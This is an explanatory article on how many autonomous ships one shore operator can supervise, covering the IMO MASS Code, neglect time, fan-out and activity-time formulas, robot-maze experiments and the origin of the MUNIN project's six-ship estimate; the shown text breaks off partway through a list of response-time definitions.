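# Estimating how many autonomous ships one person can supervise: neglect time, fan-out and queueing models

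## Supervising ships from shore and what the models try to predict

An autonomous ship can navigate for a time without a person in control. Regulators call it a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that makes the rules for shipping, adopted a safety code for such ships, the MASS Code. The full text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The code loosely defines a MASS as a ship that can operate independently of people "to a varying degree". The loose definition is probably sensible, because one ship may steer itself along a planned route while engineers on board tend the machinery, and another may cross an ocean with nobody aboard. Jung, Harre and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres*, a study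 for the European Maritime Safety Agency, expect navigation, propulsion and machinery on the same ship to reach different degrees of automation. Crewless ships are still few, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), though the number of successful trials is growing.

A remote operations centre, called a shore control centre in older sources, is the shore facility from which people monitor these ships and, when needed, control them. The operator is the person at the desk who supervises one or more ships. IMO wants a human master responsible for every ship in every mode of operation, and the master may be ashore if nobody is on board. A ship has only one master at a time, but the Code does not prohibit a master from having more than one ship. Palbar Misas, Tam and Jones, in *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience*,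 allow for masters who oversee several at once.

### What an operator does

Much of the operator's job is checking each ship's position against the plan, its engine readings, the weather ahead and the state of the data link at set intervals. The operator also prepares and uploads the voyage plan before departure, and can send a new one if conditions change.

The rest of the operator's work is unscheduled. An alert appears when the automation meets a situation it cannot resolve or a reading drifts out of range. The operator then has to work out what is happening and accept the automation's proposed manoeuvre, choose another, or take control. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, doubts that people who have long lost the skill of handling a ship can steer one entirely by hand. Giving the ship a heading and a speed, or dragging points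 of its route across a chart, may be safer. The operator also does a good deal of talking, answering pilots, ports, coastal traffic services and other ships, whose radio calls the automation may relay to the centre.

These jobs give the operator very different amounts of time to respond. Jung and colleagues borrow the idea of a response deadline from an earlier research project, AUTOSHIP. The deadline is the latest moment, counted from the ship's request, at which an operator's action can still help. An engine temperature rising slowly towards a critical value may leave 20 minutes. A sudden bank effect, in which the flow of water between the hull and a nearby bank or shoal pushes the ship off course, leaves less than one minute.

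The operator has to reach the desk, understand the situation and be ready to act before that deadline. An officer on a ship's bridge who has followed the situation from the start may be ready within seconds. Porathe thinks an operator who has been busy with a different ship is more likely to need minutes. If that is right, an operator supervising several ships can't be relied on to respond to a problem with a one-minute deadline, except on the ship currently on the screen. The automation has to handle such problems alone, or the ship needs its own operator whenever they could occur.

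### A voyage as a workload

Such problems depend mostly on whether the ship is in open sea, near the coast or approaching a port. On an open-sea transit, no other vessel may be in sight for hours, and the person ashore only has to make checks. A coastal passage brings crossing traffic, fishing boats, shallow water and radio calls. A port approach brings all of these in a narrow channel, often with a pilot, and ends with manoeuvring to the berth, when someone may have to control the ship directly.

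The proportions differ greatly between trades. Jung and colleagues describe two reference voyages, one by a container feeder (a small ship that carries containers between a large port and smaller ones) and one by a bulk carrier loaded with grain.

| Part of the voyage | Feeder, Germany to Norway and back | Bulk carrier, Lithuania to the Republic of the Congo |
|---|---|---|
| Sea passage | 100 hours | 21 days |
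| Pilotage | 14 hours | 6 hours |
| Manoeuvring | 6 hours | 8 hours |
| In port or at anchor | 48 hours | 16 days |
| Whole voyage | 7 days | about 38 days |

Excluding time in port and at anchor, pilotage and manoeuvring take up one sixth of the feeder's voyage but less than 3% of the bulk carrier's. Even this understates the difference, because the feeder's hundred-hour "sea passage" runs through coastal waters with dense traffic and many offshore structures. A third ship in the study, a ferry between Germany and Denmark, crosses ten nautical miles and a major shipping lane in about an hour, then berths and starts again, nearly all day and every day. According to the study, its operators will spend much more time in direct control than in monitoring. They would have little attention left for a second ship.

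So any estimate of ships per operator applies only to a particular stretch of water. The planners of MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned ships that ran from 2013 to 2015, envisioned one operator supervising six ships on the open ocean, fewer in complex waters and probably only one during mooring. Porathe, who took part in the project, suggests planning each shift as a mix of these three situations, since geography and normal traffic patterns are known in advance.

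### Meeting another ship

Encounters with other vessels are harder to schedule. An encounter is a meeting close enough that one or both vessels may have to manoeuvre under the collision regulations, the international rules of the road at sea, whose present form dates from 1972. When two powered ships meet head-on, both turn to starboard (right). When their courses cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way. An overtaking ship keeps clear of the one it overtakes. The ship with the right of way must hold its course and speed, but it may act once it becomes clear that the other is not giving way, and must act when the other can no longer avoid the collision alone. In fog or other restricted visibility, a separate rule applies and neither ship has the right of way.

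The rules contain few numbers. As Porathe points out, they require early and substantial action, taken "in ample time" and with regard to good seamanship, and the navigator has to judge what that means. Programmers have to turn these terms into distances and angles, and the right values depend on the weather, the traffic and how close the ship is to land.

The rules also do not fix how long an encounter lasts, but simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate. If an encounter begins when two ships are six nautical miles apart, ships on opposite courses at 12 knots each (a knot is one nautical mile an hour) would meet in 15 minutes. The same ships approaching each other at right angles would meet in about 21 minutes. A ship at 14 knots would take an hour and a half to catch up with one ahead of it at 10 knots. The time for a decision is shorter in every case, because a turn must be made early to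 be safe. In heavy traffic, the next encounter may begin before the first has ended.

### Why the number matters

The number of ships one person can supervise matters to owners mainly because of wages. A desk staffed around the clock needs 168 hours of work a week, which takes more than four people on forty-hour weeks, before allowing for leave or illness. If every ship has its own desk, the owner has moved much of the watchkeeping crew ashore and is still paying their wages. The staffing cost per ship halves with two ships to a desk and falls to a sixth with six.

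Industry writers already talk as though supervising several ships at once were the natural direction. Gilissen (2026), in *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*, sees the start of a shift from one operator per vessel to operators who oversee several at once. Haagensen (2026), an executive of the marine survey company Ocean Infinity, describes coastal surveillance in the Middle East in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*. Several vessels work at the same time under one centre ashore, whose operators step in when required. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, presents vessels that navigate themselves and notify navigators ashore when they need support, with one onshore bridge crew for several vessels. Such accounts need careful reading, because a centre or a bridge crew may consist of many people, possibly one operator for each vessel.

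Regulators have to consider that two of those vessels may need the same operator at once. The MASS Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator, but the owner must justify the number to the flag state, the country that registers the ship. A centre that operates several ships should hold a separate minimum manning document for each, and a master plan for watchkeeping approved by every flag state concerned. IMO notes that if a flag state has approved a centre's operators for one ship and the owner adds a second, the approval may need to be reviewed. The owner's summary of who does what should make it possible to evaluate the operators' expected workload. Operators should also have "ample time" and enough information to understand a situation before they take over, though the Code doesn't specify how much time.

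The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument, and IMO plans for a mandatory version to enter into force on 1 January 2032. In the meantime, owners and flag states need a way to decide how many ships one person can supervise, and they have little to base that decision on. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the methods used to analyse hazards on automated ships and found that only a few studies explicitly consider the centre ashore.

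### What the models measure

Models of this problem exist, and a cook with several pans of risotto on the stove can illustrate their main quantities. Each pan can stand for eight minutes before the rice begins to stick. Those eight minutes are the pan's *neglect time*, the time a person can leave a machine alone before its performance falls below a chosen threshold. Stirring a pan takes two minutes. This is its *interaction time*, the time a person must attend to a machine to bring its performance back to an acceptable level. While the first pan stands, the cook has time to stir four others, and so can manage five. The number of machines one person can supervise at once is the *fan-out*, which the simplest model computes from neglect time and interaction time alone.

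Now suppose two pans begin to stick at the same time. While the cook stirs one, the other goes on sticking. The time a machine spends needing attention without getting it is its *wait time*. The last quantity is *utilisation*, the share of time the operator is busy with tasks. With five pans the cook's utilisation is 100%, so after a single interruption, such as a phone call, every pan is late and the cook has no idle time to catch up. A prudent cook would take four pans, or three. Queueing models describe how jobs line up for a person who can do only one at a time, and they can be used to work out how many pans the cook should give up.

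These quantities also apply to a ship supervised from shore. Its neglect time may be many hours in mid-ocean but only minutes in a channel. Its interaction time includes the minutes the operator spends working out the situation. The response deadline limits its wait time, and missing that deadline can do serious harm.

These models were developed outside shipping. Neglect time and fan-out come from work on ground robots, where researchers wanted to know how many machines one person could direct. Drone researchers then added the time a vehicle spends waiting for the operator. The queueing approach is older and comes from studies of pilots, who divide their attention among instruments and controls, and of air traffic controllers, who handle a stream of aircraft. In these settings requests for attention tend to come often. An experimenter can put someone in charge of a few simulated robots and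 record many interventions in a single session, most of them much alike, so their average is meaningful. The experimenter can also fairly safely assume that one robot getting stuck in a corner does not make the next one more likely to get stuck.

Ships differ from this pattern in three ways. First, their requests should be rare. Porathe thinks a mature autonomous ship must run under automatic control 99% of the time. Second, requests may be long, since an encounter can last more than an hour and an emergency needs attention until it is over. Third, requests may cluster, because ships of one company can sail into the same gale or lose the same satellite link. IMO has provided for this by saying that any abnormal situation affecting more than one ship should count as an alarm. It is therefore an open question whether models built on frequent, similar and independent interventions hold for rare,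 long and clustered ones.

An accident on a crewed ship shows how an average interaction time can mislead. On 23 March 2019 the cruise ship *Viking Sky* was sailing down the Norwegian coast with 1,373 people on board. Porathe reports that between five and nine in the morning its diesel generators produced 18 alarms for low lubricating oil, each of which cleared within seconds. The next alarm came more than four hours later, at 13:37, in a severe gale. By 13:58 the generators had shut down and the ship had lost all power and propulsion. It drifted to within a ship's length of grounding before the engine crew restarted the generators after about half an hour. If the day is counted as 19 interventions, 18 lasting a few seconds and one lasting about fifty minutes, the average interaction time is about three minutes, though no intervention lasted close to that.

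## Computing fan-out from neglect time and interaction time

The simplest way to estimate how many ships one person can supervise is to assume one fixed neglect time (NT) and one fixed interaction time (IT) for every ship. The number of ships can then be calculated from these two times by division.

This example uses invented figures for a fleet of identical ships. Each ship needs 20 minutes of the operator's attention at a time. It can then go 480 minutes without attention in open sea, but only 40 minutes near the coast, where it spends one tenth of its time.

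### The repeating cycle

Suppose all of an operator's ships are near the coast. The operator attends to ship A from 9:00 to 9:20, and A can then run unattended until 10:00. In the meantime, the operator can attend to ship B until 9:40 and ship C until 10:00, when A needs attention again. If the operator also had a ship D, A would have to wait until 10:20. From then on, every ship would wait 20 minutes for attention in each round.

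The operator can therefore supervise three ships. In general, the number of other ships that the operator can attend to while the first one looks after itself is NT divided by IT. Adding the first ship gives the fan-out:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Fan-out is 40/20 + 1 = 3 near the coast and 480/20 + 1 = 25 in open sea. A fractional result is rounded down, so 2.6 means two ships. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, write the formula in this form and call the result an upper bound. An operator may manage fewer machines than this, but can manage more only if the machines get worse service.

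### Attention demand

The same number follows from the share of the operator's time that one ship takes. Each cycle consists of IT minutes with the operator and NT minutes without, so the share is:

attention demand = IT / (IT + NT)

The attention demand is 20/60, or one third, near the coast and 20/500, or 0.04, in open sea. An operator can't use more than 100% of the available time, so the largest number of identical ships one operator can supervise is 1 divided by the attention demand. This equals (IT + NT)/IT, which is again NT/IT + 1.

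Olsen and Goodrich (2003) introduced the measure in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They were computer scientists at Brigham Young University who wanted to compare the screens and controls people use to direct robots. They call the time an operator has left after attending to one robot *free time*. An operator with a single ship in open sea has 96% free time, and supervising more ships is one way to use it.

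Olsen and Goodrich warn that more capable automation may not raise fan-out even if it lengthens neglect time, because neglect time and interaction time are connected. They imagine a robot that accepts its instructions as statements in formal logic. It might run unattended for a long time, but a person might need so long to write the instructions that the attention demand goes up. Something similar could happen at sea. Better automation would probably handle the easy encounters itself and pass on only the hard ones. If the neglect time in open sea doubled to 960 minutes, but each request then took an hour instead of 20 minutes, fan-out would fall from 25 to 17.

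### Fleets with some ships near the coast

Attention demand is most useful when the ships are not all in the same situation. The operator adds up the demands of the individual ships, and the total must not exceed 1. For the invented fleet, the test allows these combinations:

| Ships near the coast | Ships in open sea that still fit | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 16 | 17 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
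| 3 | 0 | 3 |

The first ship to reach the coast displaces nine ships in open sea from the operator's desk. (It takes up as much time as eight and a third of them, including itself when it was still in open sea, and the rest is rounding.)

Crandall and colleagues propose a stricter test for mixed teams of robots, in which each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. Under this test, a single ship near the coast, with a neglect time of 40 minutes, limits the operator to two other ships, wherever those are, whereas the demand test allows sixteen.

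The stricter test rules out an arrangement that would work for this fleet. The operator could spend 20 minutes of every hour on the coastal ship and the other 40 on a different two of the sixteen ships in open sea. This would cover all sixteen in eight hours, just within the time they can be left alone. But it depends on a timetable, because if three of the sixteen need attention in the same hour, the coastal ship or one of the three has to wait. Three ships in total would be safe without a timetable, as long as the operator attends to them in turn.

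The demand test can also pass a fleet that one person cannot supervise. For example, an operator might have one ship near the coast and one in open sea that needs attention only once a day, but for a whole hour. Their demands add up to about 0.37, so the operator seems to have plenty of time. Once a day, though, the coastal ship, which can be left alone for only 40 minutes, has to wait the full hour unless the operator can interrupt the work on the other ship. The stricter test rejects this fleet because 40 minutes is less than 60. Both tests are worth applying to ships, because their interventions may differ greatly in length.

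### Averaging over a voyage

An operator who keeps the same ships from port to port needs a fan-out figure for the whole voyage. Each ship in the invented fleet has a demand of 0.04 for nine tenths of the voyage and one third for the tenth near the coast. The time-weighted average is 0.069, which gives a fan-out of 1/0.069, or a little over 14. The tenth near the coast accounts for almost half of the total demand.

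Fan-out has to be calculated from the average demand over time, not by averaging fan-outs. Averaging the fan-outs gives nine tenths of 25 plus one tenth of 3, or 22.8, but 22 ships with an average demand of 0.069 would need about one and a half operators.

Even the correct average does not show how often the operator will fall behind. An operator with fourteen ships has enough time while no more than one is near the coast. With two there, the total demand is 1.15, and the operator falls behind. If the ships move independently, two or more will be near the coast about 42% of the time.

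The owner could instead transfer ships approaching land to a group of operators who handle only coastal traffic. A fleet of 100 ships would have about 90 in open sea, which need 3.6 operators at 25 ships each, and ten near the coast, which need 3.3 operators at three ships each. The total is 6.9 operators, or 14 ships per operator again. Rounding up to whole people gives four operators in each group, or an average of 12.5 ships per operator, provided the number of ships near the coast stays at about ten.

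So the same ships give a fan-out of 25, 3 or 14. The figure an owner should plan with depends partly on how the centre divides the work and partly on how long a ship can safely wait, which the formula leaves out.

### What the formula takes for granted

The calculation treats both times as fixed. Suppose instead that half of the interventions near the coast take 10 minutes and half take 30. The average is still 20 and the fan-out is still 3. But if ships B and C each need 30 minutes, the operator gets back to A after an hour, even though A can be left for only 40 minutes. Short interventions at other times do not undo that delay.

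The fan-out formula also treats the ships as independent. Crandall and colleagues call robots independent when no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. Cargo ships on separate voyages probably meet both conditions on a quiet day. But several may still need help at the same time, for instance in the same gale, and then a formula based on averages does not predict the operator's workload in that hour.

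The fan-out formula also leaves out the time ships spend waiting for the operator. In the coastal example, the ships need attention at 9:00, 9:20 and 9:40, exactly when the operator becomes free. If all three needed it at 9:00, the last would wait 40 minutes, but the fan-out would still be 3. The formula fits an operator who always knows which ship is due next and goes to it without delay. Real operators have to notice that ships need attention and choose which to handle first, and they sometimes choose wrongly. The resulting waits require a separate correction.

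Finally, the formula has no term for the time it takes to switch from one ship to another. Crandall and colleagues point out that a robot's performance may keep falling while the person works out what the robot is doing, so the person has to turn to the robot before its performance reaches the lowest acceptable level. Switching time can be counted as part of the interaction time, but an experimenter who times people supervising a single ship will probably miss it, because those people never switch. If switching adds five minutes to each intervention, the fan-out falls from 25 to 20 in open sea and from 3 to 2 near the coast.

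### Activity time

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) used simulated robots to test whether people behave as the formula predicts, and found a problem with neglect time. The robots could run by themselves for much longer than people left them alone. Users steered a robot away early when they saw a dead end coming, or gave it a short journey because they did not trust it with a long one.

They therefore worked with *activity time* (AT), the time from a person's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. A robot can be active without being neglected. If the user doubts that it measures distance correctly, for example, the user may watch it all the way to its goal. In that case activity time is long and neglect time is close to zero. Olsen and Wood write fan-out as AT/IT, and connect the two times as follows:

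AT = O × IT + NT

Here O is the overlap, the fraction of the interaction time during which the robot is also working. A car has an overlap of about 1, since it moves while the driver steers, and almost no neglect time. Its activity time is hardly longer than its interaction time, so a person can drive only one car at once. A factory robot has an overlap of 0, because it stands still while someone sets it up, but it may run for months after a day of setup.

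Dividing both sides by IT relates this version to the earlier one: AT/IT = NT/IT + O. With full overlap (O = 1), this is NT/IT + 1. With no overlap (O = 0), it is NT/IT, because AT/IT counts the working machines and leaves out the one stopped for service. Near the coast, an operator with three ships would have all three moving if they keep sailing during an intervention, and two if each has to stop. Most ships would keep sailing while the operator studies the situation, so the overlap at sea should be close to 1. It would be close to 0 for a ship that holds its position until somebody answers.

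### Measuring fan-out with robots in a maze

The most direct way to measure fan-out is to give people more and more robots until the extra ones no longer improve the result. Olsen and Goodrich call this point the performance plateau. The measure is realistic because it shows what a person gets done with a given number of robots, but it takes many trials. Olsen and Wood considered a case where the plateau lies somewhere between 4 and 12 robots. An experimenter would have to test each number separately, with enough people to average out their differences, on tasks that last from 20 minutes to several hours.

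They chose an easier method, which Olsen and Goodrich had also described. They gave each person more robots than anyone could use, checked at regular intervals how many were active, and took the average as the fan-out. They admit that this is only an estimate, since each person also had to keep track of the unused robots.

The task was to find targets in a maze on a computer screen, most of it hidden until a robot had been there. People directed each robot by dragging a small square to its destination. The robots came in three types with the same controls. The "simple" robot went straight towards the square and stopped at the first obstacle. The "bounce" robot could slide past obstacles as long as it kept getting closer. The "plan" robot could see a certain distance around itself and work out a path within that area.

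In early sessions some of the paid students made little effort, so the researchers held races with cash prizes. In the first competition eight people each ran eight races, two with simple robots and three with each of the two other types. Everyone had 10 targets to find with 18 robots, and the obstacle density was 35%. A second competition used mazes with an obstacle density of 22%.

| Robot type | Obstacle density | Mean fan-out | Mean activity time | Interaction effort |
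|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bounce | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Plan | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bounce | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Plan | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

The last column shows *interaction effort*, which is activity time divided by fan-out. Much of an interaction takes place in the person's head and can't be timed, so Olsen and Wood use this measure as a stand-in for interaction time, but only for comparisons. All three robots had the same controls, so their interaction effort should be the same if the formula holds. It stayed at around 3 while fan-out rose from about 1.5 to 9, and the differences between robot types were not statistically significant in either competition.

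This supports the formula less than it seems to. The average number of active robots equals the number of commands times the average activity time, divided by the length of the race. Dividing the activity time by the average number of active robots therefore gives the average time between commands, apart from small differences in averaging. The experiment showed that people gave commands at much the same pace whichever robots they had. That finding is useful because the formula needs a steady pace, but it is not a separate measurement of how long an interaction takes.

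Interaction effort varied more in two further competitions. In one, people used a smaller display and had to scroll to see the whole maze, which raised interaction effort by 25% to 46%, most of all for the simple robots. In the other, Olsen and Wood varied the robots' speed. Between the lowest and highest speeds, the average number of bounce robots people kept active fell from 4.44 to 1.62, and interaction effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53. The researchers attribute the lower effort to people spending less time checking on robots and switching between them when they have fewer.

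If they are right, interaction time grows with the number of machines. The effort per robot was 39% higher at the lowest speed than at the highest. A similar rise would increase the invented fleet's interaction time from 20 minutes to nearly 28 and reduce its fan-out in open sea from 25 to 18. A percentage measured in a maze can't be assumed to hold for ships, but the direction is plausible, so using an interaction time from trials with one ship will tend to make the fan-out too high.

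The speed trials also illustrate a warning from Olsen and Goodrich that one can lengthen neglect time just by slowing a robot down. Suppose a ship near the coast slows to half speed, so it takes twice as long to reach each hazard and can be left alone for 80 minutes instead of 40. The operator can then supervise five ships instead of three. But five ships at half speed carry only as much cargo in a week as two and a half at full speed, so the owner gets less transport per operator despite the higher fan-out.

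Counting active robots would be hard to apply to ships in open sea. In the maze, a neglected robot soon stopped, so the count fell when the operator couldn't keep up. Eighteen ships in mid-ocean would keep sailing for hours with nobody at the desk, so the count would be 18 whether the operator was good or bad. An experimenter would learn about the operator's performance only from the rare moments when a ship needed help.

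### The origin of MUNIN's six ships

MUNIN's figure of six ships per operator on the open ocean, the best-known number in the shipping literature, amounts to the same calculation. Porathe (2022), in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships*, traces it to a procedure in which the operator would spend ten minutes of every hour "virtually onboard" each ship, checking a few key readings. The interaction time is therefore 10 minutes and the neglect time 50 minutes, which gives a fan-out of 50/10 + 1 = 6.

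Neglect time has a different meaning here, though. In the maze it depended largely on how long a robot could keep going, whereas MUNIN's 50 minutes depend on the operator's knowledge of the ship. The operator visits each ship hourly to stay "in the loop", meaning familiar enough with the ship to step in. A ship left alone for longer than an hour would not necessarily be in difficulty. Porathe gives no measurements to support the ten minutes or the hour.

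At six ships, the visits fill the whole hour, so a single 20-minute request makes every later visit 20 minutes late. Porathe jokes that with age the answer would now be five ships, followed by ten minutes for coffee or a convenience break. This is sensible planning, because with ten spare minutes an hour, the operator could get back on schedule two hours after a 20-minute interruption by skipping the breaks.

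MUNIN's planners did provide some spare capacity, but through extra staff rather than within each operator's workload. *Control centre for unmanned ships* (Rødseth, 2014), a presentation by one of the project's researchers, allots a relief operator, a supervisor, an engineer and a captain to every five operators and their 30 ships. That is five ships per operator if the relief operator is counted, or 3.3 ships per person across all nine staff. An owner who budgeted wages for one sixth of a person per ship would underestimate the wage bill considerably.

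Rødseth listed these ratios as assumptions in March 2014, before the project had begun its trials. A month later, Porathe (2014) repeated them for "mature technology" in *Human Factors in Remote Monitoring and Control of Unmanned Vessels*, and warned that several ships might need the operator's attention at once. By the time of *Final Report* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015), the six ships had become the main hypothesis of the trials, which were inconclusive on whether one operator could handle two events at once. None of these three documents mentions a ten-minute visit. The visit may well have been the original reason for the six, as Porathe recalls, but it is also possible that the planners chose six first and then found a timetable to match.

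In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, Arholm (2019) describes a different timetable, with five minutes of active monitoring for each ship followed by 30 minutes of passive monitoring of all six. This account is second-hand, as Arholm credits it to Man and colleagues, whose *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* (2018) reports simulator trials with six participants. Arholm also notes that MUNIN's report does not explain how the number of ships was chosen or how the monitoring routine was tested.

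Both accounts add up to an hour for six ships, but they differ in how busy the operator is. With five-minute visits, active work takes up half the hour. If the operator can break off passive monitoring whenever a ship needs attention, the other half is available for requests, and a 20-minute interruption fits into it without delaying any visits. Counting only the active minutes, the formula would allow 55/5 + 1 = 12 ships. If passive monitoring needs the operator's full attention, the operator is as busy as in Porathe's version.

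In open sea, requests from each ship in the invented fleet take 4% of the operator's time. If the operator handles these in addition to a ten-minute visit to each ship every hour, each ship takes almost 21% of the operator's time, which leaves time for four ships. With five-minute visits, each ship takes about 12%, and the operator has time for eight. Both numbers are far below the 25 ships possible when the operator only answers requests, because the routine visits take two to four times as long as the requests.

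## Measuring how long a ship can be left alone

Nobody measured the invented fleet's neglect times, and MUNIN's 50 minutes came from a timetable. An owner with real ships has to find out how long each one can go without a person's attention. Robotics researchers have a method for this, but they developed it for machines that get into difficulty within a minute, and only parts of it apply to ships.

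### The neglect tolerance curve

Neglect time is a point on a curve. The curve, called neglect tolerance, plots a machine's performance against the time since a person last attended to it. Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, define it as a random process:

V_N(π; t_off, c)

V_N is the robot's performance while the operator is busy elsewhere, t_off is the time since the operator turned away, and c is the complexity of the surroundings. The symbol π covers both the robot's automation and the screen and controls, because how well the robot does alone depends partly on what instructions a person was able to give it.

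"Random process" means that performance at a given moment can take a range of values, each with some probability. One robot may still be driving 30 seconds after its operator turned away, while an identical robot is stuck in a corner. Researchers usually plot the average.

The curve for a joystick-steered robot drops almost vertically as soon as the operator looks away. The curve for a fully autonomous robot is flat, though often at a lower level of performance than a person at the controls could reach. Most robots fall somewhere between, and more complex surroundings make the curve drop sooner.

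Neglect time ends when average performance drops below the chosen threshold. A lower threshold gives a longer neglect time and usually a higher fan-out, but the robots get less done on average. Because neglect time depends on the threshold, it is hard to interpret when the threshold isn't given.

### Locking people out

Olsen and Wood found that people seldom leave a robot alone long enough to show how well it performs unattended. Crandall and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2005 experiment by locking people out of the controls.

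Forty students with no experience of the robots guided them through simulated mazes towards goals. A student worked with a robot for as long as seemed useful, then clicked a button to leave it. The computer picked a neglect time at random and blocked access to that robot for that long. Meanwhile the student guided a second robot or, if both were blocked, added and subtracted two-digit numbers. These secondary tasks kept the student from thinking about the first robot, and using a second robot also doubled the amount of data collected.

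The experiment compared three ways of directing a robot:

| Method | What the person does | Imposed neglect times | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Steers by joystick while the robot avoids obstacles | 10 seconds | 15 |
| Point-to-point | Tells the robot what to do at the next junction | 5 to 30 seconds | 48 |
| Scripted | Sets a series of points for the robot to visit | 10 to 60 seconds | 57 |

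Each student took part in three ten-minute sessions, for a total of 120 sessions across 20 mazes. The researchers measured performance as how much closer a robot got to its goal in a short time, divided by the distance it could have covered in that time at its top speed of 30 inches a second. A robot heading straight for the goal at full speed scored 1, and a stationary one scored 0. Software estimated complexity from the robot's sensor readings and movements, combining the number of branching paths and the amount of clutter into a number between 0 and 1.

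At a complexity of 0.35, scripted robots still averaged about 40% of capacity after 30 seconds of neglect, while the other two kinds were at or close to zero. With a threshold of 40%, the scripted robots had a neglect time of about 30 seconds.

The researchers repeated the study with a real robot in a condemned building, where eight students played Tetris while locked out of the controls. Scripted control had been clearly superior in the simulator. With the real robot, it again held up better under neglect, but point-to-point control reached a higher peak. Crandall and colleagues attributed the change largely to uncertainty in the real robot's position estimate, which meant that points on the map did not always match the right places in the building. A simulator can make automation look better than it is by giving it more accurate information than it will have in real use.

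The team also checked whether curves measured with one method at a time could predict how a person would do with three robots. They made predictions from the curves of 13 people and compared them with the results of 24 others, who had to collect nine goals. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes, people with mostly point-to-point robots finished much sooner than predicted, because they spread the robots out and ignored any that had no goal nearby. Ignoring a robot did no harm in a maze, but an operator ashore can't ignore a ship just because it is inconvenient.

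Locking people out would be possible with ships, but slow. For example, imposing neglect times of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24 hours, twenty times each, would take 1,100 ship-hours, or about 46 days with one ship, and nothing would happen for most of that time.

### A safety limit as the threshold

Progress towards a goal is a reasonable measure for a robot in a maze but nearly useless for a ship, because a neglected ship usually keeps sailing. If one ship in a thousand ran aground at the start of its first day alone, the average progress of the thousand that day would fall by a tenth of 1%, which is too little for any productivity threshold to detect.

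The average also doesn't show how performance varied between robots. A figure of 40% after 30 seconds could mean that every robot was moving at 40% of its useful speed, or that four in ten were at full speed and the rest had stopped. The second is probably closer to the truth, because a scripted robot drives until it gets stuck or runs out of points to visit. The total work done is the same either way, but a ship owner needs to know how many ships have "stopped", meaning they have a problem that nobody is dealing with.

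Crandall and colleagues end their paper by mentioning a kind of threshold that would suit ships better, which is to leave a robot alone for only as long as one is "90% confident that the robot won't fail". For ships, though, 90% is far too low. In open sea, each ship of the invented fleet starts a new cycle every 500 minutes, so a 10% chance of failure in each cycle would mean a failure about every three and a half days. Ten years of open-sea sailing contain about 10,500 cycles, so an owner who accepts one failure per ship in that time needs to be 99.99% confident that the ship won't fail in any given cycle.

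"Failure" should probably include any hazard that required human intervention and didn't get it in time, even if the ship escaped harm by luck. Collisions and groundings alone would be too rare and too expensive to learn from.

A limit of this kind is much stricter than an average. Suppose hazards arrive at a constant rate, on average one every 480 minutes. The chance of getting through t minutes without one is e^(−t/480), which is only 37% at 480 minutes. An operator who wants to be 90% confident that no hazard will arise before they return has to be back within about 51 minutes. For 99% confidence, they have less than five minutes.

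Returning to a ship sooner prevents hazards only if each visit makes the next stretch safer. If hazards came at a constant rate whatever the operator did, frequent visits would only let the operator discover them earlier. In practice, the operator can check the vessels within radar range and the weather ahead and adjust the route, so the first half hour after a visit is likely to be safer than the eighth hour. A useful neglect curve for a ship would therefore plot the risk of an unattended hazard against the time since the last visit.

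### Separate values for separate conditions

That curve will differ between stretches of water. Crandall and colleagues could describe a maze with a single number, but a ship's surroundings vary in several ways at once. Four voyage phases (open sea, coast, port approach and berthing), three levels of traffic, and good or bad visibility already make 24 combinations, and each may have its own neglect time.

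Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, propose organising these combinations with an operational envelope, the full set of conditions in which a ship and its control centre are designed to work. The envelope covers geography, weather, traffic and the state of the ship's equipment, and it assigns each job in each condition to a person, to the automation or to both. The car industry's equivalent, the operational design domain, doesn't include this division of work.

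Their example is a voyage between Orkanger and Trondheim in Norway. The outward trip has ten legs and port operations, and the return trip has ten more. Many are similar, so the researchers group the twenty into six general situations. They then divide three functions (navigation, cargo handling and energy production) into eight combinations of task and conditions. For instance, the automation navigates in normal traffic in sheltered water, and the operator takes over in dense traffic.

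Grouping conditions like this also reduces the number of measurements needed. But two situations with the same division of work can still differ in risk, so the neglect time for each group has to be the shortest found for any situation in it.

Someone also has to decide where one condition ends and the next begins. *MASS operations in port calls* (Braga and Fjørtoft, 2025) gives illustrative limits for normal operation, including wind below 10 knots, current below 5 knots and visibility above 3 nautical miles. When a value passes its limit, the ship moves to a warning state, then to a state that calls for direct control, and finally to a fallback. But the wind limit for the warning state is 8 knots, lower than for normal operation, even though the ship should enter the warning state when the wind rises. A wind of 12 knots therefore fits neither state. Rødseth and colleagues rule out such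 gaps by requiring that, for each function, every condition inside the envelope belongs to exactly one set of responsibilities.

Conditions can change after the operator has turned away. The table gives 480 minutes for open sea, but if a ship is two hours from the coast, the operator should check it again within two hours. Charts show where the coast is, but they can't predict fog or a fishing fleet, so the automation has to detect these and alert the operator.

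### Deadlines that the automation calculates

If the automation can raise the alert early enough, the operator may not need to know in advance how long the ship will cope. Rødseth and colleagues build their scheme on this idea, using two times:

- T_MR, the *maximum response time*, is the longest an operator will need to get ready to act.
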